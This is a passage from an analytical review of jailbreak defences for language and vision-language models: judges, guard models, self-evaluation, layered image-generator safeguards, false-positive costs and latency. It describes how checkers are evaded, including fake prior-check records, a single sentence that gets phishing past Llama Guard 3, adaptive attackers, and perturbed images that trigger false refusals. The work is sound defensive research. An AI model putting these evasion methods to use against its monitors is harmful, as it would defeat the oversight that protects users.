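Checking the answer added more protection than combining the two input measures. In the fixed test on Qwen, the combined input measures would have let through 18.3% without the answer check, barely better than spotlighting alone. The check cut that to 9.7%. On Llama, it cut the figure from 6.0% to 4.0%. Bayoumi and colleagues could calculate the figures without the check because they had kept the answers it suppressed. The two input measures also tended to fail on the same requests. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting in the adaptive test also got past the self-reminder.

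The answer check caused a minority of the wrong refusals. On a set of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, the full defence raised the rate of wrong refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The check accounted for 16 of the 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

Even so, the attack succeeded on 45% of the requests to Qwen. Hiding the request from the reviewer does little good if the reviewer can't detect the harm in what it is shown. The same defence worked far better on Llama, although its advantage there over the self-reminder alone was small enough to be due to chance.

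Most of the rise came from repeated attempts. When the attacker couldn't see the replies and was told only that each attempt had failed, it still beat the full defence on 41 of 100 requests to Qwen. That compares with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test.

The test is less severe than it sounds. The attacker could learn only from the replies that an answer check existed, and nobody optimised an answer to get past it. Ten attempts is also not many. However, grading errors may account for some of the increase, because the attack stopped at the first answer graded as harmful.

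The study has no images in it. A multimodal version would share MLLM-Protector's blind spot for answers that are harmful only alongside the picture.

### The same attacks on different judges

A second text-only study, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), tested whether some kinds of checker are more robust than others. It gave several judges identical attacks under one set of rules. One judge was Jev, a commercial product that writes no text. The customer defines questions in advance, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt, and Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. The study calls this kind of judge "typed". The other judges included two OpenAI models, three GLM models and Llama Guard 3.

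The attackers could add text to the harmful item but had no access to the weights. They knew the questions because Jev's maker publishes a recommended list. Here an attack succeeds if the judge passes an item it had flagged without the attack. The test did not include any answers from a protected model.

The table shows results for two of the tasks, with 100 harmful items in each. Input moderation means flagging harmful requests. The phishing attack adds fake records of an earlier check that cleared the email.

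| Judge | Moderation: strongest attack succeeds | Phishing: caught without attack | Phishing: fake records succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 61% | 28% |
| GLM models | 15–28% | 77–81% | 8–11% |

On moderation, Jev was clearly harder to fool than the OpenAI models, and fake records never worked on it. On phishing, the same kind of fake record got flagged emails past Jev, and the GLM models did best both with and without an attack. With the fake records, Jev would still catch about 44 of the 100 phishing emails, and the GLM models about 70.

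Li and colleagues suggest that Jev does well when there is a clear rule to check and less well when it has to weigh many weak signs together, as in a suspicious email. The results fit this, but they come from only one task that calls for overall judgement and one collection of emails.

The moderation figures are also hard to interpret. The strongest attack left the harmful request in place but changed what the message finally asked for, so a direct answer might do little harm. The OpenAI models may have classified the message by the answer it asked for, while Jev classified it by the request inside it. Nobody recorded what an assistant would have written in reply, so it is unclear whether passing the message was a mistake. Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17% for the general models.

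In the study's largest failure, adding one sentence about the email's purpose made Llama Guard 3 pass 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same sentence had no effect on Jev and succeeded in 0 to 28% of cases against the general models. Llama Guard 3 was trained mainly to moderate conversations rather than detect phishing, and it had caught only 52% of the phishing emails before the sentence was added. A similar sentence had the opposite effect on another specialised model, Prompt Guard 2, which is small and trained to spot injected instructions. It flagged 100% of the injections it saw, up from 66%.

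Small differences between the judges mean little, because the general models' decisions sometimes changed without any attack. When Li and colleagues sent the same moderation request again, those models reversed up to 8.6% of their decisions. Jev reversed 1%, and Llama Guard 3, which was retested only on the emails, reversed none.

The team also tested an attacker that adapts to each judge's responses, with at most eight queries per moderation request. The attacker got 5 of 50 requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, a gap that could be chance. Hiding the judges' probabilities, so that the attacker saw only the final decision, didn't clearly help either judge, with 4 of 50 requests getting past Jev and 14 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra. Jev's speed also helped the attacker. The full search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost five cents, while the same search against GPT-6 Astra took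 about 1,600 seconds.

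## Whether the checker and the model fail together

A checker with a mediocre record is still worth having if it catches the attacks that beat the protected model. A more accurate one adds little if those are exactly the attacks it misses. Harmful output reaches the user only when the model gives a harmful answer and the checker then misses it, so

$$P(\text{harm shown}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{model failed})$$

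where the bar means "given that".

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of attacks, and the checker's developer reports that it misses 10% of harmful items. If the checker also misses 10% of the attacks that succeed against the model, harm gets through in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attacks. If it misses 60% of them, which is possible with the same reported miss rate, harm gets through in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of attacks.

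The 12% is higher than the checker's overall miss rate, which would be impossible if both rates were measured on the same attacks. But reported miss rates usually come from the developer's own test set, which may contain few attacks of the kind that beat this particular model, so they are not an upper bound on the harm.

Operators need to know the checker's miss rate on inputs that have already made their model fail. Few studies measure this, so much of the evidence is indirect.

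### Reasons to expect shared failures

McCauley and Schulz (2025) argued in *Same Model, Different Hat*, a post for the security vendor HiddenLayer, that a judge of the same type as the model it guards inherits that model's weaknesses. In their text-only demonstration, though, the judge caught the attack until they aimed it at the judge as well. They had no access to the weights but could word the attack however they liked. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that images computed with the weights of one vision encoder also affected many models that the attacker had not used.

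One image could mislead both the protected model and an external guard model with a similar vision encoder. Attacks don't always transfer between models, though. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* found little transfer between guard models for attacks that trigger false alarms.

An attack designed to beat both the model and its checker is also a special case. An ordinary jailbreak targets only the model, so even a judge with the same weights may catch the result. In Brown and colleagues' output-only test, Vicuna blocked all of its own harmful answers.

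### Whether separately trained models break on the same prompts

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how much two models' failures overlap when the attack was not designed for either model. They wanted to know whether a model's weak spots come from its training data or from chance events in a single training run.

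They started with 25 text datasets. For each dataset, they took three public 1-billion-parameter language models trained on it in separate runs. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The team then made two versions of each of these 75 base models, for a total of 150 models. Both versions got the same further training, including safety training, but with the examples in a different order.

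Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The prompts were ready-made text with no limit on wording, and using them required no access to weights. The team recorded how often each model did not refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Success of the strongest prompts on the other model |
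|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99% |
| Same data, different run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93% |
| Different data, different run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 92% |

Here, a jailbreak is "reliable" if the model fails to refuse it in at least 90% of attempts. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model. It shows their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first.

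Most of the drop in correlation comes from changing the run, and also changing the data makes little further difference. This order held for all 25 datasets, and the gap between the same run and a different run also appeared in smaller models. Repeating a run with its original seed didn't reproduce the weak spots either. Chang and colleagues did this twice for one base model, and the correlation among the models from the three runs was only 0.844. Tiny differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations seem to be enough to change the result of training.

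Which attack worked best also depended on the run. Some of the prompts wrapped a harmful request in one of 91 templates. The most effective template was the same in 67% of pairs of models from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. An attacker who can download the base model of a company's guard model can therefore find attacks that work on the guard model more easily than someone who has to practise on an unrelated model. This fits the earlier result that images computed on LLaVA and Qwen also misled safety evaluators built from those models.

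The automatic grader often missed refusals. It gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, while an audit suggested 27.8%, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. On the hand labels, models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 in uncorrected correlation, compared with 0.203 on the grader's labels.

### What this means for a copy used as a judge

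The study's title suggests that a separately trained checker would fail independently of the model. The figures don't support that, because a correlation of 0.811 is still high. To see what it means for a safeguard, let $a_i$ be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to request $i$, and $b_i$ the chance that the checker misses it. If luck affects the two separately, the share of requests that end in harm is

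$$\overline{a_i b_i} = \bar{a}\,\bar{b} + r\,\sigma_a \sigma_b$$

The bars stand for averages, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ for how much the chances vary between requests, and $r$ for their correlation.

Suppose the model's and the checker's failure rates both average 28%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (the standard deviation is invented). If the two rates were uncorrelated, harm would get through on 7.8% of requests. With the study's correlations, it gets through on 16.7% for a checker from the same pretraining run, 15.1% for one from a different run on the same data, and 14.9% for one trained on different data. Using a checker from a separate run helps, but most of the shared failure remains because some requests and some jailbreaks are harder for every model.

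This calculation applies to a checker that blocks a request whenever a second model would refuse it, which is roughly how Guo and colleagues' LLM-Pipeline works. Another copy of the protected model is close to the worst choice for such a checker because it has the same weaknesses. It helps only when random variation makes it refuse a request that the protected model answers.

In self-evaluation, a copy of the model judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, but Chang and colleagues measured only whether models refused. Gemini-3-Flash recognised many of the jailbreaks it didn't refuse, so a correlation near 1 in refusals doesn't imply a similar correlation between refusing and judging. Nobody has yet repeated the study with models as judges.

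A guard model fine-tuned from the protected model's base lies somewhere in between. The two share a pretraining run. Pairs that did so in this study had a correlation of 0.984, but they also had the same safety training in a different order. Training one model as a moderator might lower the correlation. Guard models from other companies may also be more independent than 0.779 suggests, since all 150 models in the study had the same architecture and very similar safety training. The largest had 1 billion parameters and none could process images, so the exact figures may not apply to a current multimodal assistant.

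### A detector that advises the model

Some designs combine an external detector with the model's own judgement. In *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), a general model such as GPT-5-mini first sorts the user's text and image into one of 45 categories, such as fraud or self-harm. Each category has a short list of what the answer should and shouldn't do, and an action (block the request, redirect it to something safe, or let it through). SHIELD puts the list and the action in front of the user's input and sends everything to the protected model.

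For a request about hacking, for example, the added text tells the model to explain good security practice and not to provide an exploit. The approach should avoid some needless refusals because it treats a mild insult differently from a terrorist plot. However, "block" is only an instruction to the protected model, which still writes the answer. If the jailbreak makes the model ignore that instruction, the detector's correct verdict has no effect.

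Ren and colleagues tested five models on 100 attacks from each of five sets. Four of the sets, including FigStep and SIUO, need no access to the model's weights and place no limit on the image. The fifth contains computed image perturbations of unstated size. The table shows the share of attacks that got a harmful answer and the share that got a useless one, such as irrelevant or meaningless text. The models refused the rest.

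| Model | Harmful answers | Useless answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% |

With SHIELD, harmful answers became more common on two of the five models, contrary to the abstract's claim that it "consistently lowers" jailbreaks. On Llama 3.2 Vision, the defence doubled the rate of harmful answers, though it also raised the rate of clear refusals, which users may prefer to nonsense, from 21% to 52%.

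The most likely weak point is the protected model. Replacing SHIELD's classifier, GPT-5-mini, with another small model changed the rate of harmful answers by at most one percentage point on the two models tested. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that SHIELD is robust to the choice of classifier, but it would also happen if the classifier's verdict mattered little. On LLaVA-1.5, a general safety instruction with no classification cut harmful answers to 54%, compared with 56% for the full system.

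SHIELD lowers the formula's first factor when the model follows its instructions, but it adds no second factor. An operator could instead use the same classifier to stop "block" requests before they reach the model, and then the classifier and the model might fail separately. The study doesn't compare the two approaches.

### Several defences inside one model

Operators can also combine defences that all act on the protected model. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 28 single and combined methods on LLaVA-1.5. The study excluded external detectors, so it doesn't show how a model and a separate checker work together.

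To see how each defence worked, researchers asked the model whether it would refuse a request and measured the probability it assigned to refusing. Safety reminders and safety training raised that probability for both harmful and harmless requests, an effect the researchers call a "safety shift". Rewriting the request, for example by adding a description of the picture, tended to widen the gap in refusal probability between harmful and harmless requests, which they call "harmfulness discrimination". Random noise had very little effect.

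The table compares some of the combinations on LLaVA-1.5-7B with what two independent filters would achieve. If one stops 15% of attacks and the other 20%, together they should stop 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. The attacks are ready-made MM-SafetyBench inputs, which need no access to weights and have no limit on the image. The last column covers harmless requests from MOSSBench that look suspicious. The undefended model answered 97% of them.

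| Combination | Attacks stopped by each alone | Expected if independent | Stopped together | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example refusals + safety training | 15%, 20% | 32% | 60% | 77% |
| Statement of intent + safety reminder | 7%, 12% | 18% | 36% | 86% |
| Picture description + safety reminder | 9%, 12% | 20% | 34% | 79% |
| Example refusals + safety reminder | 15%, 12% | 25% | 18% | 94% |
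| Picture description + statement of intent | 9%, 7% | 15% | 9% | 98% |

Similar methods overlapped, so combining two ways of rewriting the request stopped no more attacks than using the better one alone. Combinations of different methods often stopped many more attacks than independent filters would, which can't be explained by each method just catching its own share.

A threshold would explain why two defences can work together when neither works alone. Suppose the model refuses when its refusal probability reaches 50%, and a particular attack leaves it at 20%. If each defence adds 20 percentage points, one raises it only to 40%, but both raise it to 60%. Harmless requests that start near the threshold can cross it in the same way, which is probably why the strongest pair also refused so many of them.

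Long and colleagues recommend pairing methods with different effects when helpfulness matters. That advice depends on the model and the test, because the picture description with a safety reminder kept 96% of harmless MM-SafetyBench requests but only 79% of those in MOSSBench. (Anyone who consults the paper should know that it uses "inter-mechanism" for pairs with the same mechanism and "intra-mechanism" for pairs with different ones, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

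An external detector can produce the threshold effect only if its output changes the model's input, as in SHIELD. A separate detector that blocks answers can only catch what the model gets wrong, so its value depends on the conditional miss rate, which is how often it misses those wrong answers.

### OpenAI's image generator as a deployed case

OpenAI's reports on its image generators contain figures from a commercial system with several layers. The same formula applies, although the output is an image instead of text.

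OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) described the chat model as the first line of defence because it could decline to start the image generator. Classifiers could then block the prompt. After an image was generated, further classifiers and a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies could block it.

OpenAI tested the later layers with and without the chat model's refusals. The test prompts could be worded in any way, and the people and programs that wrote them did not need the model's weights.

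| Test prompts | Unsafe output | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Computer-generated | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

The chat model stopped about a third of the unsafe output that the other layers missed on the testers' prompts, a fifth on the computer-generated ones and 4% in realistic scenarios. It added some protection of its own, but it more than doubled the wrong refusals on the testers' prompts. We can't tell how closely its failures matched the classifiers', because OpenAI didn't report how often the chat model refused unsafe requests overall.

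OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) comes closer to providing the data the formula requires. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and a grading model judged each picture ten times. OpenAI then checked which of the unsafe pictures each layer would have caught. The prompt check judged the request, and the image check judged the finished picture. In "thinking" mode, the system reasons about the request before generating an image.

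| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check misses | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Image check misses | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Both miss | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Both would miss if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe pictures that would reach the user | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The thinking model produced unsafe pictures less than a third as often as the instant model, but the final rates were nearly equal because the checks missed three times as large a share of the thinking model's unsafe pictures. Applying the 3.9% miss rate from instant mode to thinking mode would have given a final rate of 6.7% × 3.9% = 0.26%, but the measured rate was 0.84%.

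OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn a hostile request into a safe picture. This probably removes the most blatant cases and leaves subtler ones, which are also harder for the checks to catch. So a checker's recall can fall when the model it checks improves, even if nobody changes the checker.

The two checks failed almost independently. In thinking mode, both checks missed the same 58 unsafe pictures, where about 56 would be expected if they failed independently. In instant mode, they both missed 27, where about 20 would be expected. One check reads what the user asked for and the other can examine what the model drew, which may be more useful than having two different models read the same request. All these figures depend on the grader. If it misses the same kinds of unsafe picture as the image check, those pictures aren't counted as unsafe.

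By September 2026, OpenAI's list of layers had changed. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists policy checks by a language model before generation, followed by a multimodal monitor that checks the input text and images and the output image. It no longer lists the chat model's own refusal as a layer, though the chat model may still refuse requests. The monitor is clearly an external detector, but the policy checks could be a form of self-evaluation, because OpenAI doesn't identify the language model that runs them.

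For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the hostile prompts produced safe pictures, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. The blocked share covers all the safeguards, including the checks that stop a request before there is a picture for the monitor to judge, so 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or 95%, is not the share of unsafe pictures that the monitor catches.

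Out of 1,000 prompts, the safeguards blocked 219, and about 11 others produced unsafe pictures that got through. If the policy checks stopped 100 of the 219, the monitor caught at most 119 of 130, or 92%. If they stopped 200, it caught at most 19 of 30, or 63%. The published figures fit either case. The 95% figure isn't the recall of all the layers together either, because some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures. OpenAI labels the column "unsafe generation blocked", but requests that were stopped early never generated a picture.

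The results varied by type of harm. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts, and 0.52% gave unsafe pictures. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2%, and 2.86% gave unsafe pictures, the highest rate of any category. Nudity is often easy for a checker to recognise, but a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like any other diagram. The rate for extremism was 0.00%, but the percentages in that category fit a sample of only 39 prompts, and a true failure rate of several percent could easily produce no failures in so few.

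The prompts were also a fixed set, so nobody reworded a request after it failed, whereas Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker did. A fixed set can also miss whole kinds of failure. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes one such kind, from an investigation that the BBC reported, in which slightly altered harmless prompts led ChatGPT to draw graphic violence.

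Even switching from one fixed set of test prompts to another can affect the results. In April, fewer than 0.9% of the test prompts led Images 2.0 to produce unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. In the September report, the same product is the baseline, and its rate is 1.64%. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed between the two. Sunburst's rate of 1.09% is not statistically significantly different from that baseline. OpenAI has since released a newer version (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

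XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found that 52% of outputs from Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, were safe on the T2ISafety benchmark, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the prompts and grading differ. They also don't separate each model's failures from those of its filters.

The two generators failed differently, though. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a dangerous prompt and draw something milder. Seedream relied more on blocking, and when a prompt got past its filters, the picture was often highly toxic. A prompt that a filter misses does less damage if the model would draw something harmless anyway.

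## False alarms, delay and cost

A claim that a checker is robust means little without its false positive rate (FPR), because a checker that blocks every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. A checker that stops too many ordinary users is also a security problem, because the operator will eventually loosen it or switch it off.

Even a rate that sounds low can cause trouble, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its checker has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, so only 950 of its 50,900 flags, or 1.9%, are right. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and $R$ and $F$ are the recall and FPR, then

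$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

This tends not to show up on test sets. The same checker has a precision of 95% on a set in which half the items are harmful. For half its flags to be right in the service, its FPR would have to be about 0.1%. At that FPR, HiddenDetect missed every FigStep image. An FPR of 5% isn't a pessimistic assumption, since the judges in *Same Attack, Different Judge* flagged 9 to 27% of harmless requests.

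How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after a flag. If it blocks the request, 49,950 people are wrongly refused. ECSO or MLLM-Protector would give them a rewritten answer instead.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch out for uses much the same words as a thief. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, set several text detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then gave them harmless prompts of this kind from OR-Bench. SelfDefend's FPR rose from 4% to 55%, while HiddenDetect's rose only from 5% to 6%. (The rate in *SoK* was less than half as high, so the set-up matters a good deal.)

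Training on such prompts cut SelfDefend's false positive rate to 26% with no loss of recall, but it lowered another detector's recall from 73% to 41%.

The team ran a similar test with images, using harmless but suspicious-looking inputs and attacks from MM-SafetyBench. These attacks need no access to the model's weights and can use any image. The recall column below is calculated from the published precision and FPR, assuming that this test, like the paper's others, had equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs.

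| Detector | FPR on LLaVA | Implied recall on LLaVA | FPR on Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 44.5% | 63% | 23.6% |
| JailDAM | 27.1% | 45% | 21.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 23.4% | 32% | 11.5% |
| ECSO | 14.7% | 37% | 24.7% |
| CIDER | 12.4% | 2% | 12.4% |
| MTK | 1.4% | 29% | 7.3% |

ECSO's self-evaluation raised fewer false alarms than HiddenDetect on LLaVA but more than twice as many on Qwen-VL.

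MTK is the paper's own activation-based detector. At each layer of the protected model, it ranks stored examples by their distance from the input, records how high the nearest harmless ones rank, and flags unusual patterns. It did far better than HiddenDetect at a similar recall, but if the calculation is right, it still missed about 70% of the attacks on LLaVA. It had an advantage because its stored examples included 50 harmless inputs from the same benchmark as the test.

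Moving the threshold can't solve this for a detector that is also too lenient under attack. Zhang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect, again set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, against a text-based attacker who knew the detector and had the model's weights. The attacker could add computed text, with no stated limit on its length. By their calculation, harmful output got past HiddenDetect in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. The figures for MTK were 17% and 13%, but MTK's rankings have no gradients, so the attacker had to target an approximation of them, as in the FlowGuard test.

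Self-evaluation also inherits the protected model's caution, which even an irrelevant picture can change. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a blank image to harmless and harmful requests. It clearly shifted the models' willingness to refuse in 17 of 22 settings, making them stricter in ten and looser in seven. Safety prompts can also make a model too cautious. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one such prompt raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmless questions about pictures to 43.7% on one benchmark. Both studies measured refusals rather than verdicts, so a model asked to judge a request might behave differently.

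Requests that pair a harmful picture with a harmless question are harder to score, because a low refusal rate is not always good when a helpful answer may have to leave something out. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that nine of ten models refused fewer than 26% of such requests, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused 42%. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) measured how often models helped safely in such cases, and the best, GPT-5-Nano, did so 12.9% of the time. Models tended either to refuse outright or to produce dangerous content, and a checker that can only pass or block has the same two options.

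### False alarms that somebody causes on purpose

An attacker can also try to make a checker flag harmless requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, studies a scenario in which a rival company or a vandal posts slightly altered but ordinary-looking pictures online. A user downloads one and uploads it to an AI service with an innocent question, and the service's guard model blocks the request. The attacker has the guard model's weights but can't know or control what the user will ask.

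The study tested four open guard models on two collections of 100 everyday pictures, with user requests that were not used to make the attack. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each guard model flagged, as a range across the two collections.

| Guard model | Up to 8/255 per pixel | Up to 16/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4–80.5% | 82.8–84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 74.0–77.5% | 78.7–79.2% |
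| Qwen-Guard | 78.4–80.6% | 83.2–85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4–72.8% | 75.6–77.2% |

With unaltered pictures, the rates were at most 0.4%, partly because the researchers had replaced any request that set off a false alarm. The attacker could also choose which violation category the guard model assigned. When the attack targeted Llama Guard 3 Vision's "violent crimes" category, the model gave that label to 80.6% of the harmless requests. A false label like this could do more damage than a refusal if the service suspends accounts for repeated violations.

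Simple image processing helped only a little. On Llama Guard 3 Vision at the smaller budget, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, blurring reduced it to 67.0%, and average smoothing to 61.4%. The attacker had not prepared for any of these steps, and one who had might succeed more often.

Images made for one guard model worked on another only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time, which the paper attributes to the models' different vision encoders. An operator could therefore avoid most of this attack by using a guard model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. This may not work if the private model was fine-tuned from a public one, a case the study didn't test.

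A deliberate attack matters most for a checker that otherwise raises few false alarms. Suppose 1% of the million requests above contain such a picture and the checker wrongly flags 80% of them. That adds about 8,000 false alarms to the 50,000 the service already has. If the checker's normal FPR were 0.1%, the attack would raise the total from about 1,000 to about 9,000.

### Whether self-evaluation is exposed in the same way

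Nobody seems to have tested whether altered images can make a self-evaluation check raise false alarms. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary refusals. In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the target model's weights to alter harmless pictures by up to 8/255 per pixel. LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP refused harmless questions about these pictures 88% of the time on average, even though the attacker had used only general questions to prepare the images. As with the guard models, the images had almost no effect on models they weren't made for.

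A self-evaluation check that looks at the incoming picture uses the same encoder and weights as the model, so it is probably exposed too. An output check that reads only the answer would not be directly exposed, but that helps the user little, since the picture may make the model refuse before there is an answer to check.

A company's closed model is in a better position when it judges its own inputs, because the attacker has no weights to work with. Putting a public guard model in front of it gives the attacker the guard's weights.

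The countermeasures that Shao and colleagues tried on the protected model all had drawbacks. Adding random noise to pictures reduced the refusals but lowered LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions from 92% to about 80%. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model lowered accuracy to 78% and made answers take up to 13% longer.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024), a text-only study, tested an attack that makes guard models flag harmless requests and makes chat models refuse them. It assumed that the attacker could insert a short string, usually under 60 characters, into the template that a user's software adds to each request, which is much harder than posting a picture. When the attacker had the model's weights and the string came at the end of the request, Llama Guard 3 flagged over 97% of harmless requests and Vicuna refused at least 98%, so the model's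 own judgement was no safer than a guard model in this setting. Without the weights, the attack still worked on Llama Guard 3 in 85% of cases, but on GPT-4o in at most 15.5%.

Text strings also transferred better than images. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 worked on Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases and on Vicuna in 54.8%, but on GPT-4o in only 0.7%. The team tested two defences against the attack, but both were impractical because they cut the guard models' recall to below 30%.

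### Selective refusal

Many false alarms come from safeguards that check the input without considering what the model would have answered. *Safe responses matter* (2026) attributes over-refusal in multimodal models to such safeguards.

*Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, CNRF, that reads the protected model's activations to pick out requests that need a closer look. The protected model then drafts an answer and reviews it. The user gets the draft unchanged if it passes; otherwise, the model writes a more limited answer.

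The detector learns from pairs of requests that share a topic and a picture but differ in whether they ask for something harmful. Let $b$ be the model's internal state for the harmless request and $q$ its state for the harmful one, both in simplified form. With midpoint $m = (b+q)/2$ and direction $a = q - b$, a new request with state $z$ gets the score

$$c(z) = \frac{2\langle z-m,\; a\rangle}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

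This is −1 at the harmless request and +1 at the harmful one. In an invented two-dimensional case with $b = (0,0)$ and $q = (2,0)$, a request at $(1.5, 0)$ scores 0.5. So does one at $(1.5, 3)$, because being far from both examples in an unrelated direction doesn't make a request more harmful. CNRF combines the scores from several nearby pairs and measures unfamiliarity separately. (It can use a different internal signal for some models.)

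The table compares average attack success rates (ASRs) over five kinds of multimodal attack with refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from MOSSBench. The attacks come from existing sources and share no common limit on changes to the text or image, and nobody adapted them to these defences. The CARE defence changes the model's internal processing.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: ASR | Harmless refused | Gemma-3-12B: ASR | Harmless refused | InternVL3-8B: ASR | Harmless refused |
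|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 28.0% | 35.9% | 19.7% | 29.9% | 23.3% |
| ECSO | 32.1% | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% | 29.0% | 23.3% |
| CIDER | 33.2% | 42.3% | 33.1% | 33.7% | 24.3% | 38.7% |
| CARE | 12.4% | 84.7% | 38.2% | 19.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% |
| CNRF | 11.4% | 41.3% | 13.9% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 29.7% |

On Qwen, CARE and CNRF stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but CARE refused twice as many harmless requests, a difference that ASR alone does not show. CNRF still raised refusals of harmless requests on Qwen by 13 percentage points. ECSO added almost no refusals on any of the models, but it also gave InternVL almost no protection.

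(The paper also combines safety and usefulness into one score, but the published scores don't follow the stated formula. CARE on Qwen gets 33.75, and the formula gives about 57.)

Reviewing drafts seems to recover some good answers. In a small test on Qwen with the detector's decisions held fixed, the review step released 12 more original answers to 48 harmless requests, with no rise in successful attacks. This result depends on the model recognising harm in its own drafts, and the study did not test attacks on that step.

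### Delay and computing cost

When a check runs largely determines how long the user waits. Suppose a model shows its first words after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 10, and any check takes 0.4 seconds. An input check that runs before the model delays the first words to 0.9 seconds. If it runs alongside the model, they still appear at 0.5 seconds. An output check that needs the full answer delays them to 10.4 seconds.

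SelfDefend runs its check while the model is answering. In Wang and colleagues' text-only tests, over 95% of normal requests had no extra delay in three of four set-ups with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 80% had none in the fourth. Jailbreak attempts took an average of 0.35 seconds longer with GPT-4, probably because a refusal is short and finishes before the check. The team's own smaller checkers added an average of at most 0.01 seconds to normal requests and at most 0.39 seconds to any type of attack. The service still has to pay for a second model call on every request.

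ECSO and CNRF review an answer after the model generates it. The CNRF study measured the average time per harmless MM-Vet request and peak graphics memory use on the same hardware.

| Protected model | No defence | ECSO | CNRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.59 s, 16.6 GiB | 1.93 s, 16.6 GiB | 1.87 s, 17.2 GiB |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 s, 23.1 GiB | 3.66 s, 23.1 GiB | 3.59 s, 23.1 GiB |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.20 s, 15.5 GiB | 1.66 s, 15.6 GiB | 1.75 s, 16.1 GiB |

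ECSO made requests 12 to 38% slower but needed almost no extra memory, because it reuses weights already loaded. Those slowdowns are for the cases that need the least computation; when ECSO flags an answer, it needs two more passes of the model.

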